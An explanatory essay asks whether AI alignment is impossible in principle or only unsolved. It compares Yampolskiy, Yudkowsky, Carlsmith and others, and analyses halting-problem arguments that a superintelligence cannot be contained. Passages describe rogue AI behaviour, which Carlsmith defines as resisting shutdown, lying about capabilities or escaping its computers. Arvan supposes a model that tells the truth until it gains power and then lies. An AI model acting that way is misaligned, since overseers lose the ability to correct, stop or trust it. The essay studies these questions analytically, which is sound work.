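# Is AI alignment impossible in principle, or only unsolved so far?

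## Two criticisms of alignment proposals

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. It matters most for superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought, because people might be unable to outwit it or switch it off if its aims turned out wrong. Researchers have proposed many methods for aligning or restraining a superintelligence. Some critics argue that no method could ever work, while others argue that none of the methods proposed so far would work and leave open whether a better one exists.

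Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the more sweeping claim. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that "advanced AI cannot be fully controlled", as he had in almost the same words in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (2020). His claim is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable and that people can verify its source code.

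Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since the 2000s. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Near the top, he writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He argues that humanity is not on course to solve alignment in time.

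Yampolskiy, an impossibility critic, holds that no alignment proposal could succeed, because of a limit in logic, computation or physics. Yudkowsky is an inadequacy critic who holds that existing proposals would fail but does not claim that every possible one must.

### Alignment, control and proposals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), calls an AI superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where being better is possible. This excludes tasks like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can improve on perfect play. The AI need not be as powerful as physics allows. Companies and countries do not qualify, even though they outdo individuals at many things. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Yudkowsky, Microsoft or Brazil playing Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000 would probably have done little better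 than its best single player.

An aligned AI pursues what its makers or humanity intend, so it does no catastrophic harm even when nobody can stop it. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI, regardless of what it would otherwise do.

Alignment and control can exist without each other. If an AI ran a country's hospitals and wanted for the patients what they want for themselves, no disaster would follow if the staff lost the power to overrule it. An unaligned AI that would sabotage those hospitals given the chance does no harm while it is confined to an isolated computer and people check everything it produces. The hospital AI becomes dangerous if its makers have misjudged its aims, and the confined AI becomes dangerous if it grows capable enough to get around its restrictions.

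Yampolskiy uses an example to distinguish the two ideas more finely. A passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that a workout would be good for them. At each step, the car relies more on its own judgment of what is good for the passenger, and under delegated control the passenger is no longer in charge of anything.

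Researchers use "control" and "alignment" loosely, which makes it harder to tell what a critic is rejecting. Yampolskiy collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem, alignment, "friendly AI" and related terms, and merges them into the single question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. His "control" includes both capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what a system can do, through restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and trip wires that give warning of trouble. Motivational control, which most people would call alignment, means designing the system so that it isn't motivated to cause harm. Carlsmith notes that some people, influenced by the safety organisation Redwood Research, use "control" much more narrowly, to mean only ensuring that an AI never has the option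 of causing a catastrophe.

Many alignment researchers would consider it a success to build an AI that serves people perfectly but that people cannot overrule. Under Yampolskiy's definition it is a failure, because humanity is no longer in control. Some of what he declares impossible is therefore not what other people in the field set out to achieve.

A proposal is a stated method for making a powerful AI aligned or controllable, together with reasons to expect it to work. Yampolskiy discusses one from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who suggests that machines should learn what people value by observing how they behave. Russell calls this framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. He is optimistic because books and films hold a vast record of what people do and how others react, and because companies have money at stake. If one household robot cooked the family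 cat for dinner, he argues, its whole industry would go out of business. A critic can dispute either reason. Human behaviour may be a poor guide to human values, or the commercial pressure may not extend beyond accidents of this kind.

A forecast gives critics much less to evaluate than a proposed method does. Yampolskiy also quotes the researcher Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment in a narrow sense at 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of people more pessimistic than himself. Baumann supports these estimates partly by arguing that large resources will go to the problem once it becomes pressing. But his forecast that somebody will find a method doesn't describe one, so critics have no design to test.

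### What it would mean to solve the problem

To judge a proposal, a critic also needs to know what it has to achieve. Carlsmith starts from two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits.

Carlsmith defines safety as avoiding a loss of control. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its capabilities or escaping from the computers that hold it. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. He does not count it as loss of control if people hand power to AIs voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, even if doing so is unwise. He also leaves room for AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control, such as law-abiding AI citizens. He excludes the case of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy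 the world and succeeds, because that AI is doing what its designers intended.

Benefits, in his sense, means having access to the main good things a superintelligence could provide, such as cures for diseases. If people could use the AI to cure cancer but choose not to, they have still achieved Benefits.

Failing on Safety means failing on the alignment problem. Carlsmith sorts the several ways of avoiding failure by whether anyone builds superintelligent agents and, if so, what people can do with them.

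| Outcome, given Safety | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Can people safely draw on their main beneficial abilities? | Are the main benefits within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | The question does not arise | Perhaps, by other means |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks | Perhaps, with other kinds of AI or human effort filling the gaps |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

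The "other means" include narrow AI systems, AIs only somewhat more capable than people, and enhanced human minds. Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if they have to.

This taxonomy clarifies what an impossibility critic denies. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy recommends that nobody ever build general superintelligence, and that developers instead train powerful systems on single problems, as they have done with protein folding. This would avoid the problem while keeping a good share of the benefits. He therefore thinks catastrophe is avoidable, but that nobody can solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense, and that handling it by confining a superintelligence only gains time.

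Carlsmith's definition of "solving" is also weaker than it sounds, because it does not specify what the AI must want. Under it, the problem is solved if people can safely get a superintelligence to do its best work for them, whether the safety comes from the AI's motives, limits on its options or both. A sufficiently good system of control could therefore "solve the alignment problem" without producing an aligned AI.

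He sets aside several stricter standards. "Safety at all scales" would require that people could safely progress to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. "Fully competitive safety" would require doing so without falling behind even the most reckless rival. "Permanent safety" would rule out loss of control forever, and "complete alignment" would require an AI that shares all the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. He doesn't insist on safety at all scales mainly because the earliest superintelligences, if they are safe, can help with the more powerful ones that follow. If they try their hardest and report that they can't find a safe way forward, humans working alone would not have found one either.

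The argument is good, but it leaves a gap that Carlsmith himself points out. Somebody could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI from another laboratory was already loose, and everyone could still lose. He concedes that it sounds strange to say people solved a problem and later failed on it.

Yampolskiy will not accept a definition that permits this. He told The Great Simplification that developers need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes one mistake, however capable the AI becomes, and even if malicious people interact with it or hack it. That standard combines permanent safety with safety at all scales. It also requires protection against misuse, which Carlsmith deliberately leaves out of his definition of Safety. Yudkowsky's standard is far lower, since he would settle for a decent chance that anyone survives. Carlsmith and Yampolskiy could therefore disagree about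 whether the same design is safe without either being mistaken about the design, because it could meet Carlsmith's definition and fall far short of Yampolskiy's.

### Passing and failing

An adequacy standard is how safe a proposal must be, and how strong the evidence of its safety must be, before people accept it. An adequacy judgment is a decision about whether a proposal meets such a standard, made by someone who could have decided either way.

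Suppose a town asks two engineers whether it should build a bridge from a set of drawings. The building code requires the bridge to carry a full load of lorries in a gale, with a margin to spare, and requires the designer to supply calculations that prove it. One engineer, Anna, finds that the cables are too thin and fails the design. She would pass it with thicker cables and new calculations. She would also fail a bridge that was strong enough if the designer had no calculations to show her, because the code requires proof of the bridge's strength.

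The other engineer, Boris, believes that no bridge can stand, so he too tells the town not to build, and he doesn't need to look at the drawings first. He might be right, in which case the town should buy a ferry, and Anna's thicker cables will get people killed. But the town can't learn from Boris how this design compares with any other, and the designer can't learn what to change. Although both engineers wrote "do not build" on the form, only Anna has made an adequacy judgment.

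It is hard to tell whether a critic of alignment proposals thinks alignment is impossible or only that the current proposals are inadequate, because both kinds of critic reject every existing proposal and often give the same reasons. Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, asked Yampolskiy why the existing proposals for controlling AI were insufficient. Yampolskiy answered that he knew of no proposed solution that could scale, and of no patent or paper that even claimed a mechanism for controlling superintelligence. He said developers had only guardrails that block certain words and topics. A critic of the second kind could have given the same answer word for word.

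A talk he gave in Seoul the same month sounds even more like Anna. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he dismissed many current safeguards as "after-the-fact filtering" and argued that real control would require people to explain how a system works, understand its internal processes and predict its specific actions. He does not expect anyone to meet these requirements, so a laboratory that treated them as a standard to work towards would be misreading him. In the interview, he compares controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says he reached this view by examining the tools that control would need and showing that each was impossible.

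The inadequacy critics are about as pessimistic as the impossibility critics, but more time or a better method could change their forecast. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the view of the institute's research scientists that smarter-than-human AI will bring an "unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build it this decade. Yampolskiy's figure of more than 99% for human extinction has no date, and he does not offer it as a measurement. He told Hagens that it stands for the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, much as a physicist would put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero.

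Asking critics what proposal they would accept helps show which criticism they are making. An impossibility critic can consistently answer "none" if the proof of impossibility holds up, but an inadequacy critic cannot. Someone who says that a solution may exist, but rejects every candidate and cannot describe one that would pass, is in practice treating alignment as impossible while claiming only that existing proposals are inadequate. Yudkowsky faces roughly this charge. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They regard the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and they think that no evidence could count against it. Yudkowsky's disclaimer about impossibility does not answer them by itself, because a person can sincerely believe that a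 solution is possible and still have no idea what one would look like.

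## What "impossible in principle" can mean

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI*, Yudkowsky writes that people use the word "impossible" in two ways. They may mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or they may mean "I can't see any way to do that". He admits that whenever he had called something impossible, he had only meant that he couldn't see a way. Yampolskiy is looking for a proof. Many criticisms of alignment fall somewhere between these two meanings, so classifying them requires more than two categories.

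### Five kinds of impossibility

A thing is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself. For example, nobody could draw a four-sided triangle with any tools or under any laws of nature.

Something is physically impossible if its description is consistent but the laws of nature rule it out. A signal that travels faster than light involves no contradiction, but if relativity is right, nobody can send one.

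Some goals are impossible only with a given class of methods. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a compass and an unmarked ruler are not enough to divide every angle into three equal parts. His proof doesn't rule out other tools, and the ancient Greeks could do it with two marks on the ruler. According to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, MIRI makes a claim of this kind about "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning AI built with roughly today's machine learning. MIRI's claim is that this is probably impossible.

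Other goals are impossible in the time and number of attempts available. A thief who doesn't know the four-digit code for a stolen bank card could try all 10,000 possibilities in a couple of days if he had unlimited guesses. But the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, so his chance is 3 in 10,000. "Impossible" here means very unlikely, and it comes in degrees.

Finally, there are goals that no proposal so far would achieve. In 1902 no airplane design had carried a person in sustained, controlled, powered flight, and a year later the Wright brothers' design did. Optimists about alignment can agree that no proposal so far would achieve it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

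Four of these claims form a chain, in which each entails the next:

logically impossible → physically impossible → impossible in the time and attempts available → not achieved by any proposal so far

For the last arrow, a method that would work but takes a century to build doesn't count as an achievement, because nobody could carry it out in time. Impossibility with a class of methods is separate from the chain. A physically impossible goal is impossible with every class of methods, but a goal that can't be achieved with one class may be easy with another. To get from "machine learning can't do it" to "nobody can do it in time", a critic has to add the premise that nothing other than machine learning will be ready.

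None of these implications holds in reverse. In particular, twenty years of failed proposals don't show that the problem has no solution. Christiano thinks that clean algorithmic problems usually either can be solved within ten years or are provably impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of difficulty unless they produce a proof.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which alignment ideas succeed, but he expects them to have neither the years nor the retries. He estimates that five other groups will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group can, so even a cautious leader faces a deadline. People must also succeed on what he calls the first critical try, the first use of an AI so capable that a failure of alignment would kill everyone. He adds that either limit alone would be a grave threat.

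A claim of this kind can become false without any discovery about alignment, because governments and companies can change the time available. This makes it different from a claim of logical impossibility, such as that nobody can draw a four-sided triangle, which no amount of coordination could make false. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Transformer also cites, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

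### What "solvable in principle" leaves open

Defenders of alignment research often say that the problem is "solvable in principle". People have explained the phrase in different ways. One explanation is that somebody solves alignment in at least one logically possible world, which is a very weak claim. Suppose humanity would have solved alignment only if Abraham Lincoln had survived 1865. Alignment would then be solvable in principle in this sense, even though nobody alive today could solve it.

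Another answer is that some possible program is an aligned AI and that a physical computer could run it. This claim is stronger because it must also hold under the laws of physics, but it still doesn't settle whether people can find that program. A one-gigabyte file can take 2 to the power of 8 billion different forms. One of them may be an aligned superintelligence, but people would still need a way to identify it.

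On either reading, Yudkowsky can agree that alignment is solvable in principle and still expect everyone to die. Saying it is solvable in principle contradicts only the claim that alignment is logically or physically impossible, which is hard to defend. In another passage that *On Controllability of AI* reproduces, Yudkowsky points out that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is generalising over every possible mind, including human minds, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer". A single counterexample would refute such a claim, so nice people refute the claim that no mind can be friendly, but not the narrower claim that no superintelligence can be, because no human has had that much power over everyone else.

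### Every program, any program, no program

Critics also differ in what they generalise over. Call a computer program safe if it never performs some forbidden operation, and compare three claims:

- Undecidability: no procedure gives the right verdict on every program. ¬∃V ∀p (V(p) = "safe" ↔ S(p))
- Unprovability: nobody can prove any program safe. ¬∃p Prov(p)
- Non-existence: no program is safe. ¬∃p S(p)

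Here p is any program, and S(p) means that p is safe. V is any procedure that always finishes with the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", and Prov(p) means that there is a sound proof that p is safe.

A claim of undecidability can be true while both of the other claims are false. The computer scientist Tomás Pérez-Acle describes such a case in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). A gatekeeper reads programs that an AI assistant has written and decides which ones may run. The forbidden operation is opening a safe, and every entry in the gatekeeper's rulebook must come with finite evidence that a machine can check. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Pérez-Acle builds on this result to prove that no such rulebook clears all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

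He also describes an infinite family of programs that the gatekeeper can approve just by reading them. Each has two instructions, which load a number and return it. For example, the program that loads 7 and returns it never opens the safe, and reading its two lines is enough to prove this. So at least one program is safe, and provably so, in the same setting where Undecidability holds.

Undecidability and Non-existence contradict each other. If no program were safe, a procedure that always answered "unsafe" would always be right, and the question would be decidable. A proof of Undecidability is therefore also a proof that some programs are safe. Likewise, if p ranges only over superintelligences, Undecidability can hold only if at least one safe superintelligence is possible. A theorem about programs in general leaves open whether any superintelligence is safe, because the safe programs could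 all be simple ones like the two-line programs.

Undecidability means that every procedure gets some program wrong, but different procedures may fail on different programs, so it does not single out any one program as impossible to judge. Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that nobody can judge at present. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. They have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so either "safe" or "unsafe" is the right verdict, and with a proof of the conjecture the gatekeeper would know that it is "safe".

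Whether someone can prove a program safe also depends on the axioms they start from. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The paper concludes that an AI could be safe even if no proof of its safety exists within a given formal framework. A stronger framework might contain the proof.

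The same paper concludes from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, that no verifier "can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain". If this means that no single verifier can do so for every AI, it is Undecidability, which follows from the theorem. If it means that nobody can do so for any particular AI, it is Unprovability, which the theorem does not support. Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs, and we can prove, for example, that the program that returns 7 does so on every input.

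Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so running it for 2^m steps reveals everything it will ever do. For 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that, under standard assumptions, no checker that is always right can be much faster on the worst programs, so perfect checking of this kind is logically possible but physically infeasible.

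Some critics argue that controlling every AI in the world is impossible. *On Controllability of AI* quotes another writer's "theorem" that this global control problem has no solution. One version of the proof begins with an AI that somebody has proved safe. An attacker copies it, removes the safety features and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. The argument assumes that a provably safe AI exists, which contradicts Unprovability. It also assumes that nobody stops the attacker, so preventing this danger is as much a job for police and governments as for mathematicians.

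### A proof by paradox

Yampolskiy offers his own proof of logical impossibility for explicit control, in which an AI follows orders literally, like a car that is told to stop and does so in the middle of the highway. Suppose somebody gives such an AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to carry out an order, so either way it wasn't under explicit control. He takes the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Gödel's use of self-reference.

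Explicit control means that an AI obeys every order. But consider the order "do not obey this order". Obeying it would mean disobeying it, and disobeying it would mean obeying it, so no AI can obey every order.

If an "order" is anything that people can phrase as one, Yampolskiy is right that no AI can obey every order, but neither could a perfectly obedient person. The order "Disobey!" is contradictory only if it refers to itself. If it means "disobey my other orders", the AI can comply by ignoring the next order it hears. Designers can also limit which orders count. A lift with ten buttons can obey every order it can receive, and Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe program avoids the paradox in the same way. An AI that replied "that order makes no sense" would fail his test of explicit control without harming anybody.

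The paradox depends on an order that contradicts itself, so it doesn't apply to an aligned AI that nobody commands, such as the hospital AI once its staff can no longer overrule it. *On Controllability of AI* makes a separate argument about this case, against Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy argues that because this extrapolated humanity's wishes differ from ours, the AI would have to force them on us or replace us with people who share them. Extrapolated humanity might even come to believe that having children is wrong, and humanity would die out as the AI carried out its wishes.

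This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. Yampolskiy tries to turn it into a proof about every aligned AI by adding that a superintelligent adviser's values must "by definition" differ from ours, because otherwise the adviser wouldn't be very useful. That is a mistake. A doctor can want exactly what her patient wants, a long life without pain, and still be useful because she knows which drug to prescribe.

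Without that premise, complete human control still conflicts with a completely autonomous AI, because an AI that decides everything leaves no decisions to people. Yampolskiy derives no contradiction for the cases in between, where an AI interprets orders sensibly or guesses what people want. He describes a trade-off between safety and control, and he accepts that a system with the right balance could be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". He rules out having both safety and control "with 100% certainty". Someone who wants an AI that does no catastrophic harm, and who would accept a small chance of failure, can agree with him.

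Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky on what a relevant proof would have to show. It could show that an AI can't keep its decision-making knowably stable through many rounds of copying or modifying itself, even if a low total chance of failure is allowed. Or it could show that nobody can knowably tie the AI's decisions to the results its programmers intended, again allowing a low chance of failure. Because Yudkowsky allows some risk, a proof that perfection is impossible would establish neither claim.

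### Claims that outrun their arguments

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, switches from one sense of "impossible" to another in his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He calls alignment "a fool's errand" and concludes that we can never achieve safe, aligned language models. His argument compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has passed, but any later date would work too, and there are infinitely many such rules.

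This argument is about what people can know. At most it supports Unprovability, since a model that has learned to be honest is honest whether or not anyone can prove it. The argument also applies to people, since it is logically possible that a colleague who has told the truth for twenty years will start lying tomorrow. Arvan himself thinks that police, military and social practices can produce "adequately aligned" behaviour in AI, as they do in people. He therefore holds that alignment is impossible through programming and testing but achievable through these practices, though it remains an open question whether policing could deter a superintelligence.

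*The Alignment Trap* (2025) similarly claims to offer "A Proof of Logical Impossibility". Its supporting arguments are that safe behaviour is hard to find, check for and learn from data, and that training may make matters worse. These are obstacles to alignment by machine learning. One of its theorems is that safe policies have measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. But whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, and they are easy to name. The theorem is a problem for a developer who searches blindly, but it doesn't rule out building a safe policy on purpose.

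*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes further and claims to rule out "any computational approach to AI safety". A universal approximator is a kind of system, such as a neural network, that can approximate any function in a very wide class as closely as desired. According to the paper, an AI needs this ability to follow a complex set of written principles or to debate complex questions, and catastrophe follows from it. But universal approximation is a property of a whole family of networks, and each trained network computes only one function. Even if some networks in the family are catastrophic, showing that a particular trained network is one of them takes a further argument, and showing that every useful network is one takes a much stronger argument.

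Yampolskiy has also changed the basis for his claim. He told The Great Simplification that nobody could build an AI that never makes a mistake, because "I don't think that's a property of complex software systems." This generalisation from experience with software may well be correct, but unlike a logical contradiction, it leaves room for exceptions. His demand for a permanent ban, because "a pause is not enough", better fits the stronger claim that such an AI is logically impossible.

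| Critic or work | Kind of impossibility claimed | What the argument supports | Movement between senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Logical | No AI obeys every conceivable order; nobody can guarantee complete safety and complete control together | Yes: in his 2026 interview he argues from experience with complex software |
| Yudkowsky | In the time and attempts available | A forecast about the first critical try, with no claim of impossibility in principle | Earlier, he wrote "impossible" when he meant that he could see no way |
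| MIRI, as Christiano reports its view | With a class of methods: present-day machine learning | A judgment of what is probable | None in that report |
| Arvan, in Scientific American | Any reliable alignment of language models | Nobody can prove from tests that a model is aligned | Yes: he ends by recommending other methods |
| *The Alignment Trap* | Logical | Obstacles to finding, checking and learning safe behaviour through machine learning | Yes: from a logical claim to a claim about methods |
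| *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* | Mathematical, for every computational approach | At most, a limit on one family of systems | Yes: from that family to all of computation |
| *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* | Logical, for verification | No verifier is right about every AI; some safe systems may lack a proof in a given framework | Possibly: "no effective verifier" can mean Undecidability or Unprovability |

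## The argument from computability and verification

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to prove that nobody can control a superintelligence. It uses a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936 to argue that no algorithm could always tell whether a superintelligence was about to harm people. The central proof is short and correct, but it is about programs in general, and applying it to a particular AI takes further premises that are much easier to dispute. Many press reports nonetheless took the paper to mean that nobody can design a safe superintelligence.

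### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the sum. Others would never stop, even with unlimited time and memory, such as one that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on without an upper limit. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether the program will stop.

Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had such a procedure. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs the procedure on Contrary's own code, loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure doesn't work for every program.

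The halting problem is therefore undecidable, but people can still solve it for many programs, including the two above. Running a program can also show that it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result about stopping to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. He proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

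The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could recognise every program that squares numbers. It could then be used to find out whether any program T stops on input I. The checker would be run on a new program that takes a number, runs T on I, ignores the result and then squares the number. This new program squares numbers if T stops and never outputs anything if T runs forever, so the result of that check would reveal whether T stops. With small changes, the same method works for any other property of this kind, including "never outputs anything harmful".

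### The proof about harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. They assume, for the sake of argument, that people can define harm precisely. They then imagine a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. They prove in five steps that no such function exists.

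1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and then, once T has stopped, calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Suppose that Harm is right about every program, and apply it to HaltHarm. TRUE would mean that T stops, and FALSE would mean that it never does.
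5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can solve it, so Harm doesn't exist.

If T is the search in Pérez-Acle's example, changed so that it stops if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, then HaltHarm harms people if and only if the conjecture is false. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle this conjecture, which has been open since 1742, and every other conjecture that somebody could turn into a search.

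The program could instead stop after 1,000 steps, testing one number per step, and exit without calling the harmful routine if it has found no counterexample. It would then test only the even numbers from 4 to 2,002. A checker could repeat that search in a fraction of a second, find no counterexample and conclude that the program never calls the harmful routine.

The two programs differ by a line or two of code. Simulating 1,000 steps shows everything the shorter search will do. A long enough simulation of the unlimited search would reveal the harm if the conjecture is false, but if the conjecture is true, no simulation could confirm that the program is harmless. That would require a proof of the conjecture.

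Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, the best five-state machine anyone had found wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 volunteers in a project called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. Whether a machine stops is still undecidable in general, and six-state machines are far harder, but undecidability didn't prevent people from finding the answer for every five-state machine.

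### From every program to one superintelligence

The harm theorem is an example of undecidability, discussed in the previous section, meaning that no procedure gives the right verdict on every program. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by arguing that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a single program that can run any other program it receives as data. They also assume that it can harm humans. Its input could then contain any program, so a checker that was right about this AI in every situation would have to be right about every program.

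This assumption answers the objection that the theorem is about programs in general, not any particular one. The behaviour of a single fixed program can be undecidable if it runs whatever programs people give it.

However, an AI can simulate a program without doing what the program would do. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine". A clerk working through HaltHarm on paper could reach the line that says to harm humans, write down that he had reached it, and harm no one. The proof applies to an AI only if the programs it simulates determine whether it harms people.

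Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) take a similar step in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue from Turing and from Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable truths that any sufficiently expressive AI "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior". The clerk is expressive enough to run any program, but this doesn't make it undecidable whether he will attack his colleagues.

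An AI that carried out any program it received would clearly be unsafe as a whole, because someone could give it a program that harms people immediately. No general method could decide which of its other inputs are harmless, but this matters only to someone who wants to allow every harmless input.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The strategy therefore has to block every harmful run and permit every harmless one.

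Suppose we drop the second half of the definition and let the checker refuse any run it can't prove harmless. It might search for a proof for an hour, then permit the run only if it has found one. This checker would permit the 1,000-step search and refuse the unlimited one. The refusal would mean only that the checker had found no proof within an hour, so nobody could infer from it that the search will stop, and the contradiction in steps 4 and 5 wouldn't arise. If the checker's method of proof is sound, it will never permit a harmful run.

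Engineers already build checkers of this kind for narrower tasks. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes a certificate, a mathematical object that guarantees some property if it meets certain conditions. The software accepts the proposal only when an automatic solver, or a proof in the proof-checking system Lean, has established every condition, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the language model being right.

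A cautious checker also refuses some harmless runs, and one that refuses everything is safe but useless. In 2012 Yampolskiy recommended roughly this policy of total refusal, writing that an AI should never leave its confinement "regardless of circumstances" (quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues). Following that advice requires secure confinement but not a solution to the halting problem. By the harm theorem, every sound checker will refuse some harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone would want to run those programs.

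### The Cambridge reply

In February 2021, a month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but objects to the conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can decide whether any arbitrary program is dangerous, but engineers choose which program to build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

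CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. Designers could build one that doesn't. The problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary, so it would have little reason to run programs that had no prospect of finishing or helping.

Formally verified software supports this reply. CSER mentions that researchers have proved an operating system correct. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that, for every input it could receive, this code does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler and the hardware work properly. No procedure is right about every C program, because programmers could write HaltHarm in C, but the team still proved this particular program correct.

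Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They acknowledge formal verification but argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need this generality to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so a program restricted enough to verify would be too limited to help.

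Writing a program in a language that can express any program is no obstacle to verifying it, as seL4 shows. The rest of their answer is a prediction about engineering, and computability theory does not support it, because there is no theorem that a program must be unverifiable to be useful in an epidemic.

The prediction could still be right. The seL4 proof took roughly twenty person-years, even though the program is small and its job is precisely defined. The harm theorem assumes a specification of "harms nobody", but no one has written one as precise as seL4's.

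The Cambridge reply is also weaker for AI built with machine learning. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers, and then try to work out what they have made. They are therefore closer to someone who has received an unfamiliar program from a stranger than to the programmer who wrote "I am not dangerous". CSER claims that people could build a more transparent AI, not that they are doing so, and it warns that the unintended consequences of complex programs are "a great potential source of risk".

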